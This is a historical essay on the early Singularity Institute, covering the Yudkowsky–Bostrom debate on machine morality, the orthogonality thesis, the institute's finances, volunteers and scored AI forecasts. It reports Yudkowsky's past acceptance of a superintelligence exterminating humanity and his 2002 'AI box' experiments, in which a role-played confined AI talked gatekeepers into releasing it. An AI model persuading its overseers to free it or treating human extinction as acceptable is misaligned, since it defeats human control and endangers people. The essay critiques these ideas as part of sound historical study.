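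On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer", because the builders might choose wrong or conflicting values. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described a machine whose definition was so rigid that it kept people alive for ever but forbade them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He thought a machine that looked for correct answers might cancel out its makers' errors, but fixed values would amplify them. He gave imposed values a 1 per cent chance of leading to a paradise where the alternative was extermination, and he thought humans would then have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same controls. When Bostrom wrote that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them, Yudkowsky answered that this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". Yet two days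 earlier he had said he did not know whether torturing people for fun was wrong.

Bostrom (1998) ended this round of the exchange on 7 December by proposing to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and then give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". He admitted that humanity might be finished if the definition was wrong, but he thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let people overrule the other rules by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a truck of three billion tons that nobody could stop. Bostrom suggested climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. He also gave an argument for preserving people as a precaution, which someone unsure of morality should have accepted. The universe has room for a few humans even if they are a waste of resources,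 but if human life has great moral value, destroying it would be far worse than anything Hitler did. Bostrom hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

Bostrom was right about the premise. Yudkowsky was right that a careless definition of human welfare could be disastrous. Bostrom's democratic clause was a suggestion that did not solve this problem, because a machine would still need definitions of "human" and "decision". Together, the two objections imply that builders have to give a superintelligence its values and that this is very hard to do. Neither man argued for slowing down as firmly as they warrant, though Bostrom wanted as many precautions as time allowed.

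They returned to the subject in February 1999. Yudkowsky now claimed a formal result: in any goal system that reasoned with probabilities, lines of logic would produce goals "totally independent of what goals they start with". At most, this could show that a machine might acquire an additional goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to put an unknown goal first unless its builders designed it to treat its present goals as guesses. Yudkowsky also suggested that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems at all. Bostrom told him that he understood intelligent behaviour as "smart, purposeful action", which excludes an intelligent mind without goals.

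On 24 March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "decoupled" his AI design from objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in each choice was the most correct, and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. That addition is a major concession, because what is most correct to the AI might be very bad for everyone else.

### What the founding texts accepted

Yudkowsky still held the belief when the institute was founded, but with less confidence. On 12 December 1999, less than three weeks before he published the Plan, he wrote that the purpose of AI was to end human history "before it gets ugly". He added that nobody really knew what would come afterwards, since anyone who could predict what the AIs would do would be as intelligent as they were.

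In the Principles, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still considered this "probably true", but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness and love to a human. In his worst case, all superintelligences come to serve goals under which human beings have no meaning, and they break humans up for spare atoms. Even then, he wrote, the superintelligences might be right. People intelligent enough to understand the issues would, by hypothesis, agree and kill themselves. He refused to hope for any paradise that went against the ultimate good.

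He accepted the consequence most openly under the principle of Solidarity, where he remarked that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a shared goal. He called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. He thought "dying in the creation of something better" was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He included himself among the dead, as the principle of Globalism required, and ranked this outcome well below endless growth for everyone. He raised the possibility partly because he believed that people who had faced it openly would fear it less and think more clearly about the future.

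The passage depends on the word "better". Dying for a successor makes some sense if it is wiser and more ethical than the people it replaces, as a parent might die for a child. But if intelligence can serve any goal, the successor might instead convert the solar system into machines for calculating the digits of pi. Humanity would then have died for something that no human, and perhaps no other being, had reason to value. Yudkowsky did not consider this case in the passage. Elsewhere in the Principles he called intelligence "the essence of morality" because he considered it the essence of decision, but bad decisions also need intelligence to be effective.

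Yudkowsky's position was already changing when the institute opened. In September 2000 he wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", a possibility he had once dismissed because it cancelled out of the sum. Enthusiasm for building AI quickly outlasted the belief that a superintelligence would be moral, which had made speed seem safe. In his FAQ, Worley wrote that the chance of an AI built at that time being unfriendly, dumb or evil was "very high", and gave the example of one that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him. He expected research to reduce the danger within a few years and still advised against delay.

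### Intelligence and goals

Some philosophers have held views similar to Yudkowsky's youthful one. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an immoral person is in some way irrational. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a modern version in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that someone who knows he will be in pain tomorrow has a reason to prevent it today, even if he feels no desire to, and that another person's pain supplies a reason in much the same way. On such a view, a machine indifferent to suffering has failed to understand that suffering is a reason to act.

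The argument that a superintelligence would be moral relies on two philosophical claims. Moral realism holds that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Moral internalism holds that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. If both are true, and a superintelligence would discover the moral facts, it would have at least some motive to act well. Many philosophers who accept internalism think that this motive can be weak and that other motives can outweigh it, as when people give in to temptation. The argument therefore also needs the claim that a superintelligence's moral motive would outweigh its other motives.

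Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the opposing view its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

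The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs, or it might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side, but noted that the man could still be very skilled at planning his life around this preference. Similarly, a machine could be very powerful even if it lacked whatever faculty lets a rational being grasp moral facts.

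Some philosophers reply that the thesis is true by definition if intelligence means only skill at reaching goals. They argue that a machine that surpassed humans in every respect would also be better at reflecting on its goals. It probably would, but whether it then changed its goals would depend on the standards it used to judge them, which would come from its builders or its training. Skill at reaching goals is also enough by itself to make a machine dangerous.

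Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejected two arguments that it must be. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, which Dung said misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The second is that moral realism and internalism are both true, which Dung said rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. Yudkowsky came to deny internalism. In 2016 he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about AI risk, to say which of several statements he rejected, beginning with the orthogonality thesis. His summary included the line "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) accepted the first claim and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. By Bostrom's reasoning, the first claim does not depend on the second, so a moral realist who believes that reason motivates can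 still fear a superintelligence.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. The machines people actually build could still tend to behave decently. But the founders' argument for haste worked only if decent behaviour was far more than a possibility, or if humanity was about to destroy itself anyway.

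## Founders, money and volunteers in Atlanta, 2000 to 2003

The founders wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, which required money and people. In the Plan, Yudkowsky called for a charity that could pay for the first software and later for the seed AI and the computers to run it. Less than seven months after publishing the Plan, he set up such a charity with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel.

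### Incorporation and tax exemption

The institute was almost certainly incorporated on 27 July 2000. That date comes from the institute's own account, which Timelines quotes and which credits the incorporation to three founders. An early Wikipedia article, which a blogger copied under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. The institute's tax return for 2000 gives only the month. However, 22 July was a Saturday, when a state office is unlikely to have registered a corporation, and 27 July was a Thursday.

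The founders set up the institute as a nonprofit corporation under Georgia law. Brian Atkins signed his messages as Director and Yudkowsky signed his as Research Fellow. That September, Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer and artist, asked whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the founders had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other. Atkins added that John Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, was already spreading the ideas and planning conferences. The founders evidently wanted the institute to do research and were content to leave publicity to others.

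Tax exemption took another eight months. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute was now a public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal. The Foresight Institute (2001) published a longer version, in which Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI and Friendly AI and beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute began taking donations only in April 2001, so the founders probably paid its first costs themselves.

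### The Plan's design for an institute

In the Plan, Yudkowsky expected the institute to grow in four stages, at a pace that depended on money. He thought the arrival of money was "usually random chance". He wrote that the institute should skip the early stages if Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of Netscape, offered it ten million dollars.

| Stage | Money | What the institute could do |
|---|---|---|
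| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain charitable status, appoint a board and apply for grants |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | Employ one developer for Flare and Yudkowsky for Aicore |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Employ teams of programmers and writers, hold conventions and rent offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Build the seed AI, perhaps before a nanowar, and pay for research and publicity on a large scale |

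Yudkowsky called these figures guesses that might be wrong even in order of magnitude, because he had found very little about what charities cost to run. His main comparison was the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999. He estimated that the institute would need $100,000 to begin its first projects and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. It could also spend about $30,000 on a launch and hope to attract more money. He knew of at least three people who might work part-time if there was no money, but progress would then be "pretty slow".

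He preferred a charity to a company mainly because of the nanotechnology deadline. He thought a start-up had a 90 per cent chance of failing, and that by the time a successful one had made enough money to begin the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected investors to insist on owning the code, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers, whereas an open-source project might have one developer and a thousand volunteers. This second reason mattered much less after the institute gave up its open-source strategy for AI, within weeks of its founding.

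Charitable foundations and rich individuals would supply nearly all the money. Foundations usually pay for projects that match their own purposes, so a charity that depends on them may drift towards whatever they will fund. Yudkowsky considered offering them an AI that taught children mathematics, but only as a last resort, because it would take time and talent away from the main work. A rich supporter could let the institute decide how to use the money. Yudkowsky preferred to look for a single donor rich enough that the institute could stop worrying about money. He did not expect much from small donors, since even charities that sought small gifts typically received 80 per cent of their money from a few large gifts.

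### Who would control the AI

Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" for the organisation was a board of donors who liked the idea of a Singularity but never really believed in it. When the engineers tell them that a working seed AI is almost ready to run, the directors panic or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", built-in rules like those that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories.

His solution was to make it easy for the engineers to leave. The board would control their salaries, but their contracts would let them resign together without penalty and take the institute's contacts with them. The code would already be public. If the directors interfered too much, the engineers could say, "We'll pack up our code and leave." They would still have to find another major donor, and perhaps another supercomputer, so the board would keep some power over them.

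Yudkowsky wanted this protection because he regarded the design of the AI's goals as an engineering problem. He argued that if a board or a vote of Singularitarians could settle it, nobody could explain why a government should not. To his own question of who should decide, he answered "Well, me, of course", and then, more generally, whoever knew most about the seed AI. He trusted such a person not to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

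That trust is the weak point of the design, because an engineer may understand a machine better than anyone else and still misjudge what it will do, or want something from it that other people do not. Yudkowsky considered in detail only how the right to leave would protect good engineers from timid directors, but it would also let reckless engineers escape prudent ones. He accepted that engineers would make mistakes, but thought that making the question political would be worse.

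The arrangement also depended on the code being open source, because engineers cannot easily rebuild a project elsewhere if the institute owns the code. When the institute switched to a private research team in September 2000, the engineers lost the easiest way to leave and continue the project. This made no practical difference, because there was no AI to fight over and the chief engineer was also an officer of the institute.

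In the Plan, Yudkowsky also proposed publishing the institute's accounts and everyone's salary, so that donors could see what it had and what it needed, and so that engineers who left would know how to run a new institute. How far the institute did this in its early years is unclear. Eleven years after the founding, a prospective donor named Brandon Reinhart had to work out its finances from its annual tax returns. In *SIAI—An Examination*, Reinhart (2011) recommended that the institute itemise its spending on programmes and tell supporters more about what its researchers were doing.

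### Income and pay

Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, had no figures for 2000 or 2001. His account of the following years and the type of tax return the institute filed show roughly how small it was. For 2000, 2002, 2003 and 2004, it used Form 990-EZ, a short version of the annual *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* that was open only to charities with less than $100,000 in gross receipts and less than $250,000 in assets.

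The Institute's income was therefore below $100,000 in each of those four years. Reinhart found that it took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 except 2008, so its spending in 2002 and 2003 was also below $100,000. It had about $32,450 at the end of 2004. Since it ran a surplus that year, it must have had less at the end of 2003, under a third of the sum Yudkowsky had thought it needed to begin.

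| Year | Income | Spending | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Under $100,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2001 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2002 | Under $100,000 | Less than income | A research grant of under $100,000 |
| 2003 | Under $100,000 | Less than income | A research grant of under $100,000 |

According to the Wikipedia article, funding doubled every year from the founding to 2002. If so, the institute received less than $50,000 in 2001 and less than $25,000 in 2000. These limits are plausible but unconfirmed, because the article gives no amounts and reads as if a supporter wrote it.

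From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research rather than a salary. It stated on its returns that, because he was also an officer, it used no public funds for these grants. The money presumably came from someone close to the institute, most likely Brian and Sabine Atkins.

The total amount the Atkinses gave is uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists the donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000, and the Atkinses are not among them. The institute took in less than $200,000 in 2002 and 2003 combined, so the couple gave less than that in those two years. The institute told the public only that all its money came from individual donors. In early drafts of the Plan, Yudkowsky had worried that relying on a few large donors might make the institute lose its status as a public charity, but he later decided that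 this was unlikely.

The institute was therefore between the first two stages of the Plan. It had the legal status and board of a skeleton institute, but no one like Andreessen had appeared. It could support one researcher but could not also pay a full-time developer for Flare, which relied on volunteers.

### SL4 and the volunteers

Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid depending on unpaid work. He thought creating a Singularity was as real a job as running a factory, and that people who did it full-time should receive a salary if the institute could afford one. "Sacrifice is unnecessary to validate altruism," he wrote in the Plan. He also thought relying on painful sacrifices was impractical, because it uses up supporters' willpower in place of money and leaves them with nothing more to give when something goes wrong.

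He called a plan "solid" if it needed people to work at about 50 per cent of their greatest possible effort, and a "shoestring operation" if it needed 90 per cent. He thought a plan that needed 100 per cent would not work. He was more impressed by someone whose planning made 16-hour days unnecessary than by someone who worked them. He conceded that he might be wrong, because a plan that required a rich donor could prove more fragile than one that required heroic volunteers.

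The institute had little money, so it needed volunteers, and it met most of them online. Members of the SL4 mailing list already took seed AI seriously, so the founders could ask them for criticism or help straight away. Yudkowsky announced his papers and tried out ideas there. In March and July 2002 he ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI in a typed conversation and tried to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper" to release it. According to Timelines, both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, let the AI out.

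Writing was the volunteer work Yudkowsky most wanted. It cost the institute nothing, and people could do it in whatever time they had. He estimated that an article needed at least a thousand actual readers to bring in one person who would really help, or perhaps a hundred if they were already comfortable with ideas such as nanotechnology. He wanted articles in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, and on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. He had given up on approaching celebrities directly, because most of them avoided strangers who wanted something. They would have to read about the Singularity and then get in touch.

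Yudkowsky divided the movement's writing by how much the reader already knew. A magazine article would introduce the subject gently and point to a website with more detail. Readers who were still interested could go on to technical works such as "Coding a Transhuman AI". A writer could leave out the most alarming parts at first, but had to follow a rule that Yudkowsky called "invariance under the whole story", which meant that readers who eventually learned everything should not feel that the first article had lied to them.

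Yudkowsky's example was an article about a few humans with enhanced intelligence who help the world by making scientific discoveries. He could not honestly write it, because he expected superintelligences that would rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. He could write that smarter minds would help and leave the details vague. Under this rule, a writer may not make false statements but may choose when to tell the reader about the risks. Yudkowsky wanted people to feel drawn to the Singularity before they read a long discussion of its dangers. He argued that this was fair as long as nobody used their hopes to persuade them that the dangers did not exist.

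Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* was the kind of introduction envisioned in the Plan, though Worley was open about the dangers. On 1 October 2002 the institute released a large update of its own website, with two new introductions, "What is the Singularity" and "Why Work Towards the Singularity".

The institute had begun to organise its volunteers a few weeks earlier. On 6 September 2002 it appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator, and on 7 October it announced a mailing list for volunteers. The Wikipedia article describes Rovner as full-time, but it also calls Tyler Emerson, who joined in March 2004, the institute's second full-time employee. If Yudkowsky was the first, Rovner probably worked without a salary, a kind of sacrifice that the Plan had treated as a last resort.

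Some volunteers also spoke for the institute in public. Michael Anissimov, who had been active since about 2002, represented it at TransVision 2003, a transhumanist conference at Yale University. He spoke about accelerating progress and the possible consequences of smarter-than-human intelligence. Other volunteers worked on Flare, but most volunteer work involved explaining or promoting the project.

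### The appeal of April 2003

Yudkowsky had never wanted to run the institute and was very reluctant to do so even at the beginning. He wrote that the personality traits needed to found an organisation were well known, and that "they are not mine". In the Plan he advertised for a "founder" who would file the tax returns, telephone foundations, talk to donors, give interviews and manage projects. He wanted someone with energy, charisma, organisational talent and high intelligence, but added that "Non-perfect candidates will be considered." Brian Atkins became the institute's director, but the search for a full-time manager continued.

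On 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky posted an update about the institute to SL4. According to Timelines, he said the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He also hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality to attract such programmers.

The search for programmers was a larger change from the Plan than the search for a director. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had believed that his own ideas might be enough, and that the project did not depend on finding another genius. By 2003 the institute had dropped the open-source project meant to attract ordinary programmers, and Yudkowsky was still the only member of the private team that was supposed to replace them. With an income of less than $100,000, the institute would have struggled to employ even one more programmer at ordinary rates.

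The proposed book was also a new way to recruit. Articles about the Singularity could attract people who liked the idea, but a book about rationality might attract people who could reason well enough to build an AI, including some who had never heard of the Singularity. The institute found its executive director, Emerson, within a year. The book took much longer, and Yudkowsky wrote most of it as a long series of blog posts, which he finished in April 2009.

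## Forecasts of when seed AI would arrive, and how they fared

The institute's need for money and programmers depended partly on how long it had to build its AI. Between 2000 and 2002, Yudkowsky gave many dates. Some were targets for finishing the project, some were CRNS ("current rate, no singularity") estimates of when a technology would arrive at the present pace, and others were predictions of when the institute would succeed. Later writers have often quoted them as if he had expected each one to come true.

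Different evidence counts against targets, CRNS estimates and predictions about the institute. A missed target shows that a project failed, but the people who set it may have expected to miss it. A CRNS estimate tests someone's judgement of a whole field, while a prediction about the institute tests their judgement of their own work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied past AI forecasts and similarly separated dated predictions, such as Alan Turing's in 1950 that a machine would pass his test by 2000, from plans, which claim only that a project will succeed if someone carries it out.

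### The dates in the Plan

In the Plan, Yudkowsky set a target of 2010 to complete the project and said that 2005 would be better. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting ahead of nanotechnology. The institute could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. Later in the document he was gloomier, writing that the deadline looked more and more like 2005 and that meeting it was possible but "damned tenuous".

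Yudkowsky based his CRNS estimate for nanotechnology on Drexler's prediction of 2015, which appeared in a 1995 *Wired* article. He combined this with other experts' guesses and adjusted for what had happened since. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040 without giving a range for either. He called all these figures best guesses and said he might one day explain their origins on a separate page.

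He used the dates to work out how much faster a technology would have to develop to meet a given deadline. AI was twenty years away at the current pace, so development would have to go twice as fast to finish by 2010 and four times as fast to finish by 2005. Uploading was forty years away, so its development would have to go four times as fast just to finish by 2010.

Yudkowsky blurred his own distinction when he wrote of a "target date of 2005-2010 CRNS". A CRNS date is when something would happen if nobody intervened, but his target was the date for completing an intervention. He presumably meant that the project had to finish before nanotechnology's CRNS date.

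The Plan also contains a schedule for the first software. Yudkowsky measured most of the times in it from the day he handed the design of the Flare programming language to another developer.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-source release of Flare Zero, a simplified first version | 6 months to 1 year |
| Complete basic design for Aicore One, the first AI framework | 6 months to 1 year |
| Flare good enough for AI work | 1 to 2 years |
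| Flare with a lasting community of users | 1 to 3 years |
| Aicore One running and doing "something cool" | 2 to 3 years |
| Aicore One ready for businesses | About 1 year more |
| Aicore One with many users | At least 4 years |
| All the remaining work | 6 years more |

He called these times "wild guesses" that were more likely to lengthen than to shorten, then added joke disclaimers in the style of several programming languages. He admitted that the schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

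The first four years and the last six add up to ten, which gives 2010. But the last six years had to cover two more versions of Aicore, the self-optimizing compiler, and the seed AI, and Yudkowsky gave no schedule for any of them because he considered planning that far ahead pointless. The six years therefore look like the time left before the deadline rather than an estimate of how long the work would take. The schedule was obsolete by September 2000, when the institute replaced the open-source strategy with a private team.

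### From 2025 to 2008

By January 2001 Yudkowsky was making predictions as well as setting targets. He told the Extropians that he had changed his mind about several things, including the date of the Singularity, which had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, replied "Hooray!" He remembered a still older forecast of 2035, when he would have been 83, and noted that 2008 would come before he had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him to keep up the payments, because the range still went up to 2020. But he now thought 2025 was so far past the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on a Singularity by then.

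Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change. The main one was that he no longer imagined all of humanity networking its computers to build a seed AI, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary linked computers. He had also concluded that human-level intelligence needed a thousand to ten thousand times less computing power than he had thought. Brain cells work at only about 200 cycles a second, so he argued that the brain has to do many things at once that a fast processor could do one after another, just as a spreadsheet would need enormous parallel hardware if it ran on processors that slow.

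Yudkowsky had earlier estimated that 10¹⁷ operations a second would be needed, and that computers would reach this in 2025. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a requirement a thousand times lower would be met about 15 years sooner, around 2010, and one ten thousand times lower about 20 years sooner, around 2005. Yudkowsky did not give this calculation in his message, but it fits his new date well.

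His third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of Singularity ideas had also sped up a little. His fourth was that he had stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever draw a pension, and had started asking when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone who asks the second question will prefer an early date to a likely one, to avoid being too late. So 2008 was partly a planning date, even though he presented it as an estimate.

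Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked to see the project plan, the budget, the staffing plan and some peer review, and wrote, "Where is the beef?" Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had said only that he thought he knew how to build the AI. Before work could start, the institute had to obtain tax exemption, turn the design into something engineers could use, raise money, and hire the engineers. He had no interest in publishing the argument about computing power and felt responsible only for making his best guess from the best argument he had. Hibbert (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, thought Atkins was too critical, because Yudkowsky had shared a personal projection and had not asked anyone to believe it. That defence is fair for a mailing list, but it would be weaker for an institute that used the same dates to describe its own project, and within months the institute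 was asking the public for donations.

### How quotation changed the dates

The best-known forecast from this period concerns the institute's own AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting in 2001 that a "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The exact wording comes from Garfinkel's quotation, but Yudkowsky's messages support the forecast dates and the year he made the forecast. In January 2001 he gave 2008 as his date and 2020 as the end of his range. On 22 January 2002 he wrote that his range was "2005-2020, with the more likely range being 2008-2015". The years he considered likely had therefore already extended later.

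Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had made the range by moving both dates outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. He did not give a percentage for either range.

The dates changed as other people repeated them. In October 2001, Dan Clemmensen, the Singularitarian behind the self-optimizing compiler, wrote that he was still on track for 2006 and that Yudkowsky appeared to think 2008. Yudkowsky quoted this message in his reply. Three months later, another member asked Yudkowsky about his prediction that the Singularity would come in 2006, which Yudkowsky could not remember making. The questioner suspected that he had been confused by quoted messages, and he had probably picked up Clemmensen's date. He had also searched the archive and found a range of 2008 to 2025 for Yudkowsky, which seems to combine the new prediction with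 the one it had replaced.

The writer Kevin Kelly later made a list of Singularity predictions. He put Yudkowsky's under 2005, the earliest year in Yudkowsky's range, and Bostrom's under 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. Listing only the first year of a range makes a forecaster look much more certain, and more wrong, than he was.

The page on *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in a recent online archive of failed AI predictions also changes the wording. According to the page, he guessed that "our final stage of seed AI, going critical" would occur between 2005 and 2020, a range it reduces to a predicted arrival in 2010. The page cites Garfinkel's post as its source but attributes the sentence to *Creating Friendly AI*, which Garfinkel did not do. It is still right that the forecast failed, since no seed AI had arrived by 2020 either.

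The Plan's target has been misread in a similar way. The Plan and the 2001 forecast both give 2010, but Yudkowsky meant different things by the date. In January 2000 he thought 2010 was a deadline that the project would probably miss at the current pace. A year later he thought it was one of the most likely years for success.

### When the dates disappeared

Yudkowsky's message of January 2002 is the last dated forecast from these years that is clearly his. Other Singularitarians were also giving dates at about this time, and Worley wrote in his undated FAQ that these ranged from the time of writing to about 2030, with the earliest predictions of a sudden takeoff falling between 2005 and 2010. Most Singularitarians, he wrote, believed that if nothing had happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. Worley himself thought that by 2040 at the latest it should be possible to find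 a friendly AI by brute force, trying one program after another.

By April 2004, the institute introduced itself without naming any year. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied its introductory text, in which the institute expected humanity to become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence "sometime in the next few years or decades". The text may be older than the post, because the institute had released new introductions in October 2002. The institute therefore removed the dates from its public introduction between 2001 and early 2004.

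The institute gave no reason for the change. Yudkowsky may have become less sure, since "years or decades" covers almost any date from 2005 to the end of the century. He was also turning from how soon the institute could build an AI to how to make one safe, a question that a forecast date would do little to answer. By May 2006 he was known for distrusting predictions. When a correspondent on SL4 remarked on this and asked what to do about irresponsible ones, Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was in far too bad a state for him to repair.

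### Scoring the forecasts

| Date | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Nanotechnology, midpoint 2012, later 2010 | CRNS estimate | Missed |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality, 2015 | CRNS estimate | Missed |
| AI, 2020 | CRNS estimate | Missed, but much closer |
| Links between brain and computer that raise intelligence, 2020 | CRNS estimate | Missed |
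| People whose brains doctors enhanced in childhood contribute to research, 2030 | CRNS estimate | Almost certain to miss |
| Uploading, 2040 | CRNS estimate | Still open |
| The institute's final-stage AI, 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Prediction | Missed |

The institute missed its target. In 2010 it had no seed AI and no project close to producing one. The Plan had assumed an industry that never formed and money that never came. The miss is evidence against those assumptions, but only weak evidence about Yudkowsky's forecasting, since he had written that he could not count on success.

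The nanotechnology estimate is the only one in CRNS detailed enough to score numerically. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Nanotechnology did not arrive in that period, so his forecast scores 0.95², or about 0.90. A 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be this unlucky, but Yudkowsky had also moved his midpoint in the wrong direction in response to the latest news.

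Yudkowsky did not define AI when he estimated that it would arrive in 2020. In the same passage he wrote of "AI - the full Singularity", so he most likely meant a machine that could improve itself beyond the human level. An easier test is whether AI can match human experts at AI research, since his argument for takeoff depends on that skill. No system passed either test in 2020. The best language models of that year could write fluent paragraphs but could not plan and carry out a research project.

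As of late 2026, the easier test is nearly met. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. But the stricter test remains unmet, because no system has redesigned itself beyond human level without human help.

By the easier test, then, AI arrived about six years later than estimated, a modest error for a forecast made twenty years ahead. But that figure understates the error, because the estimate assumed that work would continue at the pace of 2000, and companies later spent vastly more on AI than anyone was spending then. Without that increase, AI would presumably have arrived much later still.

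Vinge's forecast has lasted better, mainly because he allowed more time. In 1993 he said he would be surprised by a Singularity before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same schedule and considered a Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. His range begins in the same year as Yudkowsky's but runs ten years longer, and it has not yet ended.

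The forecast for the institute's own AI fared worst. The institute gained tax exemption, the first of the steps Yudkowsky had listed for Atkins, in April 2001, but it never hired a team of engineers to build the AI, so the forecast could be called conditional and untested. There is still some evidence against its main assumption, that one person had worked out how to build a mind on ordinary computers. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times the upper end of his revised requirement, and neither he nor anyone else had a program that could use it to reach human-level intelligence. When capable AI did arrive, it needed a different design and far more computing power than he had allowed for.

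### What the misses say about later judgement

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, cited these forecasts in 2022 in response to Yudkowsky's recent claim that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. Some readers had found the claim very frightening, and Garfinkel argued that they should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. He thought Yudkowsky had a mixed record and tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

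Garfinkel began with Yudkowsky's early forecasts of nanotechnology and AI, the two misses he considered fairly clear. For nanotechnology he quoted the last version of "Staring into the Singularity", from 1999, in which Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. Yudkowsky thought recent inventions had made the graph out of date, noted that Drexler now said 2013, and himself guessed "no later than 2010". That is more confident than the Plan, where 2010 was only the midpoint. Garfinkel considered the example informative because it resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI, with Yudkowsky in both cases giving an unusually high probability to near-term disaster from an emerging technology.

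On AI, Garfinkel combined the 2001 forecast with the institute's claims for its technical work. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that a successor to the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* might let a few brilliant people build an AI.

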